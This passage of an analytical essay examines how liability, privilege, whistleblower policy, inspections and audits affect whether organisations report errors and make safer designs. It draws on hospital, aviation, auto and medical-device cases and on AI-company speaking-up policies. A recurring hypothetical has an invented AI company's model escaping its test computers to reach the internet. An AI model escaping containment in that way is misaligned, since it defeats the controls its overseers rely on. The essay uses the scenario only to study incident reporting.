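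Vaught told other staff that she had given vecuronium and admitted several errors. The hospital dismissed her in January 2018. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, although the law required it to. It told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes, without mentioning the drug, and reached a settlement with Murphey's family that barred them from discussing the details. Officials learned of the error from an anonymous tip later that year.

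Prosecutors charged Vaught, who had disclosed the error, in 2019. The state nursing board at first decided to take no action, but revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The state brought no criminal charge against the hospital, which had concealed the error, although a state investigator testified that it bore a heavy burden of responsibility.

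The prosecution treated the override as evidence of recklessness. Vaught answered that nurses used overrides every day, and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days. Her use of the override would pass the substitution test, although her failure to read the label is harder to excuse. Specialists in medication safety argued that the cabinet should not have released a paralysing drug so easily, even with an override.

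The American Nurses Association and other professional bodies warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes, and more than 200,000 people signed a petition for clemency. The warnings were forecasts and included no counts of error reports before and after the verdict, so the case is evidence of nurses' fears but doesn't show how many stopped reporting. To measure the effect, researchers could compare monthly reports from hospitals in Tennessee and elsewhere before and after the arrest and the verdict. They would also need an independent measure of error, such as the cabinets' records of drugs that nurses took out and returned.

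Neither of the aviation schemes would have helped Vaught, because both exclude accidents. If she had noticed the label in time and reported a near miss, a scheme like NASA's would have protected her for the same conduct. Marx would object that this makes punishment depend on luck. Lawmakers may find it easier to promise immunity when nobody has died, and near misses are far more numerous than accidents, so a scheme limited to them can still collect most of the available information. But it doesn't protect the person who can give a candid account after a death, when an organisation most needs one.

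### Speaking up at AI companies

Like a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude, an engineer who left a route open to the internet would be reporting her own mistake. The public argument about AI companies has mostly been about employees who think their company's own decisions are dangerous. These employees have no mistake to admit, but they may lose their jobs, their shares or their right to speak about the company after they leave.

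In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company told former employees it would not enforce the agreements. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them involved no illegal conduct. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts,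 and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, meets some of these requests. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Staff can report anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and the company says it can't trace them through the line's data. They can also go to a government authority without telling OpenAI. The policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, although an appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

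The policy treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of a safety policy, should receive an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, and an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. If someone reports that a model has inadequate safeguards, the compliance team and relevant experts review the concern, but OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. The reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee. The reporter is told when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for completing it.

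There is a reasonable case for this, because many safety concerns are disagreements about uncertain evidence, and an investigator looking for a culprit would be the wrong person to resolve them. But the procedure tests how a decision was made more than whether it was right, so it can close a concern by finding that the proper executives already knew about the hazard. To the employee who raised it, that may feel much like the unanswered reports the Australian clinicians complained about.

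The policy also differs from the aviation schemes in who receives the report and what the reporter gains. NASA can't discipline a pilot, and GAIN Working Group E recommends keeping the people who collect reports separate from those who can impose sanctions. At OpenAI, the compliance team runs the Integrity Line and is also one of the teams that investigate misconduct. Anonymity reduces the danger to the reporter, but an engineer who describes a server that only two people maintain has nearly identified herself. The policy bars retaliation for raising a concern, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver for someone who reports her own honest mistake. An employer could discipline her for the mistake and say the report wasn't the reason.

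California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to update the reporter monthly. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who maintains download servers. An open connection that nobody has used may also fall well short of the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Other whistleblower laws might protect the engineer if she reports a suspected breach of the law, but a near miss often involves no breach.

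Few AI companies had made strong commitments of their own on risk culture or speaking up in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. On risk culture, eight companies scored 10% or less. On speaking up, seven companies scored 10% or less in the detailed scores, including six at zero, although the accompanying text gives the total as eight. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest on speaking up, at 90%. Anthropic had promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation and no agreements that would stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns.

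OpenAI scored 25% for speaking up because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. Its January policy includes that promise, so a new assessment that counted the policy might score OpenAI much higher even if its managers behaved no differently. Scores within a single company also differ more than its actual culture probably does. G42 received 90% for speaking up and zero for risk culture, while Nvidia received 10% and 75%. Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice, and that a company with few public promises may have better internal arrangements than its framework suggests.

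Published policies do not show how safe employees feel. Anonymous annual surveys would be better evidence, especially if an outside body ran them and asked separately about reporting one's own mistakes and criticising management's decisions. A company could also compare the near misses that staff report with those found in its network logs.

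## Does liability lead to safer designs or to better legal defences?

A company that learns of a hazard from its staff can redesign the product, prepare for a lawsuit, or do both. To find out which response liability encourages, researchers have studied cases where a new law or a wave of lawsuits changed how much someone stood to lose. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, examined American states that limited the damages patients could win. Michelle Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed the wider research on malpractice liability and the quality of care. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied medical device makers during years of lawsuits, and Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied small aircraft after Congress cut their manufacturers' liability.

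| Study | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zabinski and Black | Hospitals in 5 states that capped damages and 26 that did not, 1999–2010 | Preventable harm rose by 16% after the caps |
| Mello and colleagues | 37 earlier studies | Most found no significant link between higher liability and better care |
| Galasso and Luo | 45 device makers, in years with and without lawsuits, 1995–2020 | Companies were about 40% less likely to seek approval for new devices during lawsuits, but later devices looked safer |
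| Helland and Tabarrok | Small aircraft before and after the manufacturer's liability ended | Accidents became roughly 14% less likely once it ended |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. Only Galasso and Luo looked directly at what companies designed.

### Hospitals after damage caps

The caps applied to noneconomic damages, which compensate patients for pain, suffering and other nonfinancial losses. Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas adopted them between 2003 and 2005. If liability had been making hospitals careful, patients in these states should have suffered more harm after the caps than patients elsewhere. Zabinski and Black looked for this in hospital records, using 22 indicators of preventable harm, such as an object left inside a patient after surgery. Each event is rare, so they pooled the indicators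 to make a change easier to detect.

The caps reduced malpractice payouts per physician by 31%, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022), which uses the study to argue for relaxing California's own cap. Deaths did not rise. Black told Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers, that hospitals made more mistakes, but not ones serious enough to kill patients.

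The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed a draft for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, found the result surprising. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid, so fewer than 2 in 100 negligent injuries lead to a payment. Insurance usually covers that payment, and doctors' premiums seldom depend on their own records. The effect may be more likely to come from hospitals, whose managers decide how much to spend on safety.

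Harm also rose about as much for events that seldom lead to a lawsuit, such as infections from a drip line, as for those that often do. If doctors had been weighing the risk of a lawsuit case by case, the events that often lead to one should have risen more. A general fall in spending on safety would explain the pattern, but so would some other change in those five states' health systems, a possibility Zabinski and Black acknowledge.

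Mello and colleagues found less support for deterrence in the research as a whole. Of the 37 studies they reviewed, 18 dealt with laws that changed liability, and eight of those covered only childbirth. Needleman objects that many of the studies were too small to detect a change in rare events, so a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't mean liability had no effect. He adds that all but one of the estimates for laws that reduced liability were consistent with worse care. This is weak evidence, because an imprecise estimate can be consistent with both worse care and no change. Zabinski and Black's comparison is the best available evidence that malpractice liability prevents harm, but it rests on five states that acted within three years of one another.

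It also does not show how hospitals prevented the harm. To avoid leaving sponges inside patients, a hospital could buy sponges with tags that a scanner detects, or tell nurses to count sponges more carefully. Either would lower the number of recorded injuries, but only the tagged sponge is a design change.

### Small aircraft and careful pilots

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok found that accident rates fell as aircraft passed that age. They attribute this to owners and pilots becoming more careful because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Pilots flew less at night, for example, and filed more flight plans.

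A manufacturer can do little to redesign an aircraft it built 18 years ago, so the study provides almost no evidence on whether liability improves new designs. It does identify a drawback of liability that the simple theory leaves out, which is that people who expect compensation may protect themselves less. How much this matters depends on what the victims can do. A pilot can cancel a flight in bad weather, but if a model escapes from the invented AI company's test computers and damages another business's servers, that business has no comparable choice.

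### Lawsuits over medical devices

Galasso and Luo matched 37 groups of federal lawsuits, containing 215,483 claims, with the defendants' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In a year without active lawsuits, a company that was sued at some point over a type of device had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new device of that type. During lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points. Rival makers of the same type of device also applied less often, but the drop was smaller. The defendants' other products were unaffected, and their patenting did not decline.

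The new devices that did appear seem to have been safer. Among the problems users reported, the share involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during the lawsuits than for earlier devices, and 47 points lower for those introduced after the lawsuits ended. During the lawsuits, companies also filed more patents that mentioned safety or failures in the title or summary.

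Galasso and Luo had no figures for how often doctors used each device, so they couldn't calculate the risk to a patient. Serious reports fell in both number and share, but a device that few doctors use also produces few reports. Doctors may also have avoided using devices involved in lawsuits on the sickest patients. The patent results don't depend on use and support the same conclusion, so together the two measures are reasonable evidence that lawsuits pushed engineers towards safer designs.

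The delay suggests that lawyers influenced when companies introduced new products. Companies returned to their earlier rate of introductions about two years after the lawsuits ended, whether the lawsuits had been long or short. If engineers had needed four years to develop a safer implant, a company in a ten-year lawsuit would have introduced it before the lawsuit ended. Galasso and Luo suspect that some companies waited because a redesign could serve as evidence that the old product was defective. People in the industry told the researchers that they worried about this, and lawyers advise clients to think carefully before redesigning during a lawsuit.

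Unmeasured events, such as bad publicity, could have caused both the lawsuits and the slowdown. To check, the researchers used two regulatory changes that affected how often people sued but should not otherwise have affected new products. The resulting estimates also show a slowdown, which supports the direction of the effect, but their size can't be right because they imply that lawsuits reduce a probability by more than 100 percentage points.

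Liability can also affect designers through their customers. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that companies patented fewer medical devices when states reduced the liability of doctors and hospitals, especially in fields where doctors face the most claims. A 2016 draft of the paper estimated the fall at roughly 14% when states capped damages. Doctors who fear a claim have a reason to buy equipment that reduces the risk of one, which gives manufacturers a reason to invent it.

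Fear among customers can have a similar effect without any change in the law. Galasso and Luo (2021) found in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* that manufacturers developed more technology to reduce radiation doses and introduced more products after news reports in late 2009 that CT scanners had given patients too much radiation. Some of the safety work that follows a lawsuit may therefore be a response to the publicity.

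Liability discouraged useful products when it fell on a company that earned little from them. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Large suppliers then withdrew from the market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found a large fall in new implant technology, although the suppliers' own research on polymers continued. Refusing to sell was the cheapest way for DuPont to protect itself, but it did not make implants safer.

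### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling small cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and disabled the power steering and airbags. A compensation fund that GM set up eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and published his report in June 2014.

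According to Valukas, the engineer responsible for the switch approved it in 2002 although it turned more easily than GM's specification allowed. Drivers complained of stalls soon after the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale in 2004. GM's engineers classed the stalls as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer and brake. They didn't realise that the airbags lost power too. In 2005 they considered a redesign but rejected it as too expensive, though it would have cost about a dollar a car. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin advising drivers to take heavy items off their key rings.

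In April 2006 the same engineer approved a stronger switch for future cars. He left the part number unchanged, so colleagues investigating the crashes couldn't see why newer cars didn't have the problem. GM didn't recall the cars with the old switch for almost eight years, and people who had already bought a Cobalt kept driving with it.

GM also controlled what its staff wrote. In May 2014, the federal road-safety regulator fined the company and published a 2008 GM training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "defect", "safety" and "rolling sarcophagus". Staff were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and "issue" or "condition" instead of "problem". Some employees told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, but he found no lawyer who had given that instruction.

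An engineering report loses nothing by leaving out "rolling sarcophagus", which doesn't tell anyone what to fix. "Defect" is different, because American law requires a manufacturer to recall a car with a safety defect. An engineer who avoids the word may also avoid asking whether the company has to act. But the presentation dates from 2008, so it can't explain the decisions of 2002 and 2005. Valukas gave more weight to the engineers' failure to understand how their car worked, and to committees in which nobody took responsibility.

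A lawsuit exposed the hidden change to the ignition switch. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. In 2013 an engineer working for her parents' lawyer found that her switch differed from a newer one. By then GM's lawyers had been handling claims about the Cobalt for years, and outside lawyers had warned them that a jury might award punitive damages. GM settled the case confidentially that September and announced the recall five months later.

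The threat of paying damages did not produce a timely recall, and it gave GM's lawyers a reason to settle quietly. But Melton's parents obtained evidence that the regulator and most of GM's own investigators had missed. A law protecting companies from such lawsuits would have removed the reason for GM's caution about wording, but no outsider would then have taken the switch apart.

### How legal privilege weakens an investigation

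GM's list of words applied to ordinary documents. After a serious failure, a company may also try to bring the whole investigation under legal privilege. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, examines how companies do this after data breaches. It draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the forensic specialists who work out how an attacker got in.

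Typically, the company calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer hires the forensic firm, so that the company can claim privilege for the findings. To strengthen that claim, lawyers often

- choose a forensic firm that doesn't already work for the company, and so doesn't know its network
- restrict direct contact between the investigators and the company's own technical staff
- tell the investigators not to recommend improvements
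- limit who may read the findings, or ask for no written report at all.

These precautions respond to court rulings. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by the security company Mandiant, although a law firm had supervised the work. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar services, and about 50 employees and several regulators had received the report. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. The features that make an investigation useful to engineers therefore also make it harder to keep secret.

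For the invented AI company, this would mean that an outside firm works out how a model reached the internet and explains it to a lawyer by telephone. The team that runs the test computers would hear only that it should close one route through the download server. Nobody would tell the team that the server software forwards traffic by default, so the next server it installs would have the same flaw.

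Interviews can reveal such practices, but not how many investigations they spoil or how many later breaches a fuller report would have prevented. Lawyers also have other reasons to take part, since a breach triggers legal duties to notify customers and regulators. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting the investigation, whether or not a lawyer runs it, and requiring the company to disclose specified forensic evidence in return. Engineers could then write down what they think went wrong, and victims would still learn what happened.

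### When a repair becomes evidence

American law already tries to remove one reason for delaying a design change. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, someone who sues over an injury can't prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning by pointing to a safety measure the defendant took after the injury. If the invented company rebuilt its test environment after a model escaped, a victim couldn't use the rebuilding to prove to a jury that the old environment was badly designed.

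The rule gives companies only partial protection. A court may admit the repair for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness, or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. If a company claims that nobody could have isolated the computers any better, the jury may therefore hear that the company did so a month later. The rule also governs only what the jury hears, so the victim's lawyers can still obtain the documents through discovery. Many federal courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair, so they may admit the report explaining why the company needed a new design even when they exclude the design itself.

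Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury in the lawsuit, which is its most important limit for companies that sell thousands of copies of a product. GM changed its switch in 2006 and Melton died in 2010, so the rule would not have covered the change even in a federal court. A manufacturer that redesigns a product after the first accident gets no protection from the rule in lawsuits over later injuries caused by the old version. It could reduce that exposure by recalling the old version, which GM did not do.

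Some judges doubt that manufacturers need a rule that keeps later safety improvements out of evidence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a man injured when his off-road vehicle crashed blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to iron. The California Supreme Court let the jury hear about the change, holding that the state's version of the rule did not apply to strict liability. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a dangerous product unimproved, and face countless more lawsuits and bad publicity, just to keep one improvement out of evidence. By contrast, a 1997 amendment extended the federal rule to product defects.

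The California court's argument is persuasive when a company has a few claims pending and expects many more, but it is weaker in mass litigation. The lawsuits Galasso and Luo studied averaged about 5,800 claims per group, so a redesign that slightly improved every claimant's chances could cost the company more than several years of injuries from new sales. They found that companies held back new devices until the lawsuits ended, which fits this calculation better than the court's prediction. However, introducing a new device is different from correcting an existing one, and companies may have made corrections promptly.

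Those lawsuits were also in federal courts, where Rule 407 applied to product defects for most of the period. If fear of creating evidence caused the delay, the rule did not remove that fear. Galasso and Luo suggest shortening the litigation instead, perhaps with a fixed timetable, so that companies don't wait as long.

### Hospitals that admit their errors

From 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated patients' complaints and openly told patients what they had found. They apologised and offered compensation if the care had been unreasonable. Otherwise, they explained why it was reasonable and defended it in court. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the programme was fully in place in 2003.

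| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%, and the hospitals spent less on compensation and lawyers. Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the programme. Still, the figures make it unlikely that admitting errors caused a large increase in lawsuits. A later study of Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes found that claims and costs did not worsen at any of them.

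Neither study shows that patients became safer, because a hospital can settle a claim generously without changing anything on the ward. There is some evidence that lawsuits also help hospitals improve safety. In 2013 the law professor Joanna Schwartz published a national survey of health-care staff and 35 interviews with people who manage risk and safety in hospitals. She concluded that malpractice lawsuits weren't significantly discouraging openness, and that they taught hospitals about weaknesses in their own practices. Her respondents had reason to present their own work favourably. Still, they were the people most likely to have felt pressure to stay silent, and many reported that their hospitals were becoming more open.

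Hospitals can offer compensation because they usually know who the patient is, what the injury was and roughly what it will cost. The invented AI company might not know whose computers a model had reached, and admitting the model's escape could invite claims from strangers whose losses nobody could estimate.

### McGregor's proposal for AI companies

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. He hoped companies would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years they mostly hadn't. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames liability, because claimants' lawyers could obtain a company's catalogue of harms through discovery. He thinks this legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited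 the outcome.

Companies do collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "incident". McGregor regards these records as valuable and neglected. They also resemble GM's "issues" and "conditions". An engineer can fix a bug without calling it a harm, but if nobody records that the bug hurt someone, engineers may fix a trivial fault, such as a misaligned button, first.

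Evidence from medical devices gives some support to his fear about records. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let the makers of about 100 types of device send some reports of injuries and malfunctions to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but not as unpublished ones did. American law generally keeps companies' compulsory reports out of civil trials, but companies still have reason to fear publication because claimants' lawyers search the public database for products to sue over.

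McGregor proposes that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements, "in a way that does not increase corporate liabilities". In the invented company, the engineer would tell the legal department that the test computers can reach the internet. A lawyer would then send the infrastructure team a requirement that no test computer may have an outside connection. The team could rebuild the isolation without receiving an account of what went wrong. McGregor says this needs careful institutional design, and he is working on it with the organisation Arcadia Impact.

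The proposal would reverse the practice Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found in data breaches, where lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements. But it may be harder to protect from disclosure. American courts generally ask whether the main purpose of a communication was legal advice, and the Capital One ruling shows that a document can lose protection if it also serves an ordinary business purpose. Producing engineering requirements is such a purpose. The requirements would be ordinary, dated business records, and if the company ignored one for six months, a claimant could ask why it had thought the requirement necessary.

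The explanation of the problem may also be lost. An engineer who reads only "no outside connections" may block the known route and miss the forwarding setting that created it. A lawyer would need an engineer's help to write a requirement that covers the cause, but involving more engineers weakens the claim that the work is confidential legal advice.

The main objection to McGregor's proposal is that it keeps evidence from victims. In a negligence case, the engineer's warning may be a victim's best proof. If the warning stays in the legal department, the victim will struggle to find out whether the company fixed the problem. The proposal also depends on lawyers whose employer benefits if they treat an incident as a claim to defend rather than a fault to correct. In the Cobalt case, GM's lawyers had information about the crashes, and the cars stayed on the road.

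McGregor could answer that victims don't benefit from records that companies are too afraid to write. This is a fair point about how companies behave today, but it doesn't justify keeping everything secret. The exchange that Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose could work here. The company would have to disclose what the model did, when, and whose systems it reached, but could keep its engineers' discussion of the causes confidential. Secrecy would also matter less to victims under strict liability.

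### What insurers could change

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), warns that insurers may not demand safer designs from the AI companies whose accidents they pay for. Insurers and their customers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety engineers, because a good legal defence can reduce a payout without reducing the harm. Forensic findings then stay hidden. The plan draws this lesson from cyber insurance, so it largely repeats the data-breach evidence and is not separate evidence about AI. McGregor contributed to the plan, and its lead author works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and would gain from a larger market.

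Trout and colleagues want insurers to require a structured forensic report before settling any major claim. Investigators would examine the company's decisions as well as the technical failure, including whether anyone ignored a warning from testing. They also want governments to change the rules of discovery so that companies gain more from sharing findings than from destroying them. They support clearer liability but oppose blanket immunity for certified companies. They favour strict liability for some catastrophic harms, because an insurer that must pay regardless of the company's legal defence will concentrate on preventing the accident.

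Requiring a report doesn't by itself solve McGregor's problem, since a claimant may ask for the insurer's copy. American anaesthetists avoided much of this difficulty in their Closed Claims Project, which began in the 1980s. They studied malpractice files only after the claims had ended, when a frank analysis could no longer affect the payment. Trout and colleagues credit the project with turning those files into better practices that helped cut deaths sharply. Anaesthetists could wait for claims to end because patients' bodies didn't change in the meantime. But claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set insurers' requirements, and by then the invented company may be testing a different model on different computers.

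## Does compliance work end in design changes or in paperwork?

An insurer's forensic report, like an inspector's or an auditor's, protects people only if the company changes something in response. Critics of compliance predict that the company will mostly change its paperwork. Researchers have tested this by measuring injuries after inspections and by classifying the corrective actions that investigators and auditors ask for.

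### Random inspections of dangerous workplaces

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has been hurt or has complained, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others would make inspections look harmful. California's regulator chose some employers in high-injury industries at random, which allowed a fairer test. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones that were not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2.1% to 17.7% for the fall in injury rates and 8.3% to 51.3% for the fall in cost. The researchers found no evidence that inspected firms lost jobs, sales or creditworthiness, or were more likely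 to close.

The Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate". The regulator chose firms to inspect at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose from, so they had to build a comparison group from firms in the same industry and region that had at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the fall in injuries.

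The same researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the full list. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the research, describes a lottery for inspections among 13,251 workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. The chosen workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three. Inspectors reached about 80% of them, and the reduction there was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive" rather than strong.

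These figures probably understate the effect, because over the following three years inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery. In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) put the reduction at 2.4 serious injuries per inspection, or 9%, over five years. An inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, so preventing a serious injury cost it roughly $4,250 on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one. Neither sum includes what employers spent on repairs. The researchers also calculated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to do the most good.

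Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. That is a large extrapolation from 409 Californian firms, each with a single site in a dangerous industry, because a workplace such as an office would have far fewer injuries to prevent.

An inspector who finds an unguarded saw can order the employer to fit a guard, which is a design change. But the employer might also have told staff to be more careful, and the injury figures can't separate the effects of the two. Inspectors also don't always confirm that the hazard has gone. The Labor Department's inspector general found that the federal regulator had failed to ensure adequate and timely correction in about 16% of the cases it cited in fiscal 2015, according to Safety+Health's *DOL OIG to OSHA*. Some of those employers may have fixed the hazard anyway. The experiments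 refute the strongest version of the critics' claim, that compliance is only paperwork, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from safer equipment.

### What investigators and auditors ask for

The evidence on the kind of remedy is better for hospitals, because researchers can use the veterans' health service's scale to grade each recommendation as a stronger, intermediate or weaker action. In 2018 Peter Hibbert and colleagues published a study of 227 investigations into serious harm at public hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria. The investigators had made 1,137 recommendations.

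| Strength of recommendation | Share |
|---|---|
| Strong | 8% |
| Medium | 44% |
| Weak | 48% |

In 72% of the investigations, the team made no strong recommendation. Teams most often proposed reviewing a policy or other document, or training staff. A 2017 American study by Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues found a similar preference at a teaching hospital over eight years. Training made up 20% of the proposed solutions, changes to a process 19.6% and reinforcing an existing policy 15.2%. Several types of event kept happening even though the hospital had investigated them repeatedly.

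The 8% is only a rough guide to the share of design changes, because the scale rates leaders' involvement as strong but rates software improvements and separating drugs with similar names as medium. The studies also graded teams' recommendations, and hospitals may have found the strong actions hardest to carry out. Even so, about half of the Victorian recommendations would have depended on staff remembering something.

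Weak recommendations don't show that compliance displaced better remedies. An investigation team may be a few nurses, doctors and managers with little training in designing risk controls. A hospital with no regulator to satisfy might produce the same recommendations, or might not investigate at all.

Safety audits seem to focus even more on documents. In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) found that the corrective actions in one large organisation's internal audit reports mostly fixed paperwork rather than addressing serious hazards. A study of one organisation can't show how common this is, but research in Norway points the same way. In *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, Bjelle and Sydnes found that companies there managed safety mostly through the experience of operational staff and wrote little of it down, whereas outside auditors concentrated on formal documents.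 Such a company can satisfy its auditor by writing more down, without changing how its operators work.

Some auditors know that companies stage what they see. Ben Hutchinson, the lead researcher on the audit study, told Kell in *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety* that auditors had described a kind of "theatre for the day". He said they sometimes had to accept evidence that technically met the requirement even though they suspected something was wrong. Hutchinson has strong views on the subject, and he took up the research after an auditor spent a few hours at his workplace, spoke to fewer than five people and announced that it had a problem with its culture.

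He gives the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand, where an explosion killed 29 men in 2010, as an example of false reassurance. Its ventilation plan claimed to follow the best international standards and listed sensible controls, but the mine could not achieve what the plan promised. A manager who had read the plan would have worried less about gas. The chemical industry has had similar doubts about its audits. Investigators criticised auditing at the Texas City refinery and the Buncefield fuel depot, which both had disasters in 2005, and Allford later asked in *The process safety audit* whether audits are a "corporate comfort blanket".

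We can't learn how often audits fail from accident reports, because hardly any of the reports discuss audits. Hutchinson went through thousands of reports while preparing *How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024). When a report didn't mention audits, Hutchinson couldn't tell whether they had played no part in the accident or the investigators hadn't looked. An audit that prevented an accident would not appear in an accident report either.

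Hutchinson also questions the common excuse that companies need extra forms to defend themselves in court. He says coroners and judges are "absolutely scathing" about documents that nobody read and training that left out the main hazards of the job. He adds that companies create most of this paperwork without any law requiring it. He bases his account on reading cases and does not count how often extensive paperwork helped or hurt the defendant. If he is right, the invented AI company was wrong to expect paperwork to protect it in court. A judge who learns that staff signed all forty checklists on the same afternoon may treat them as proof of carelessness.

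Inspections seem to do more good than audits, perhaps because inspectors examine the equipment itself, such as a saw, rather than the procedures for managing it. Inspectors can also penalise the employer, while auditors write reports for the people who hired them. But no one has compared the two in a single experiment, and the inspected workplaces were unusually dangerous, so they had more hazards that were easy to find.

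### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed a much more thorough check than any workplace audit, yet one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Airbus was winning orders for a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The FAA approved the result in 2017 as an amendment to the existing certificate. Under that procedure, changed parts generally have to meet current rules, but unchanged parts can go on meeting older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception if meeting a current rule would be impractical.

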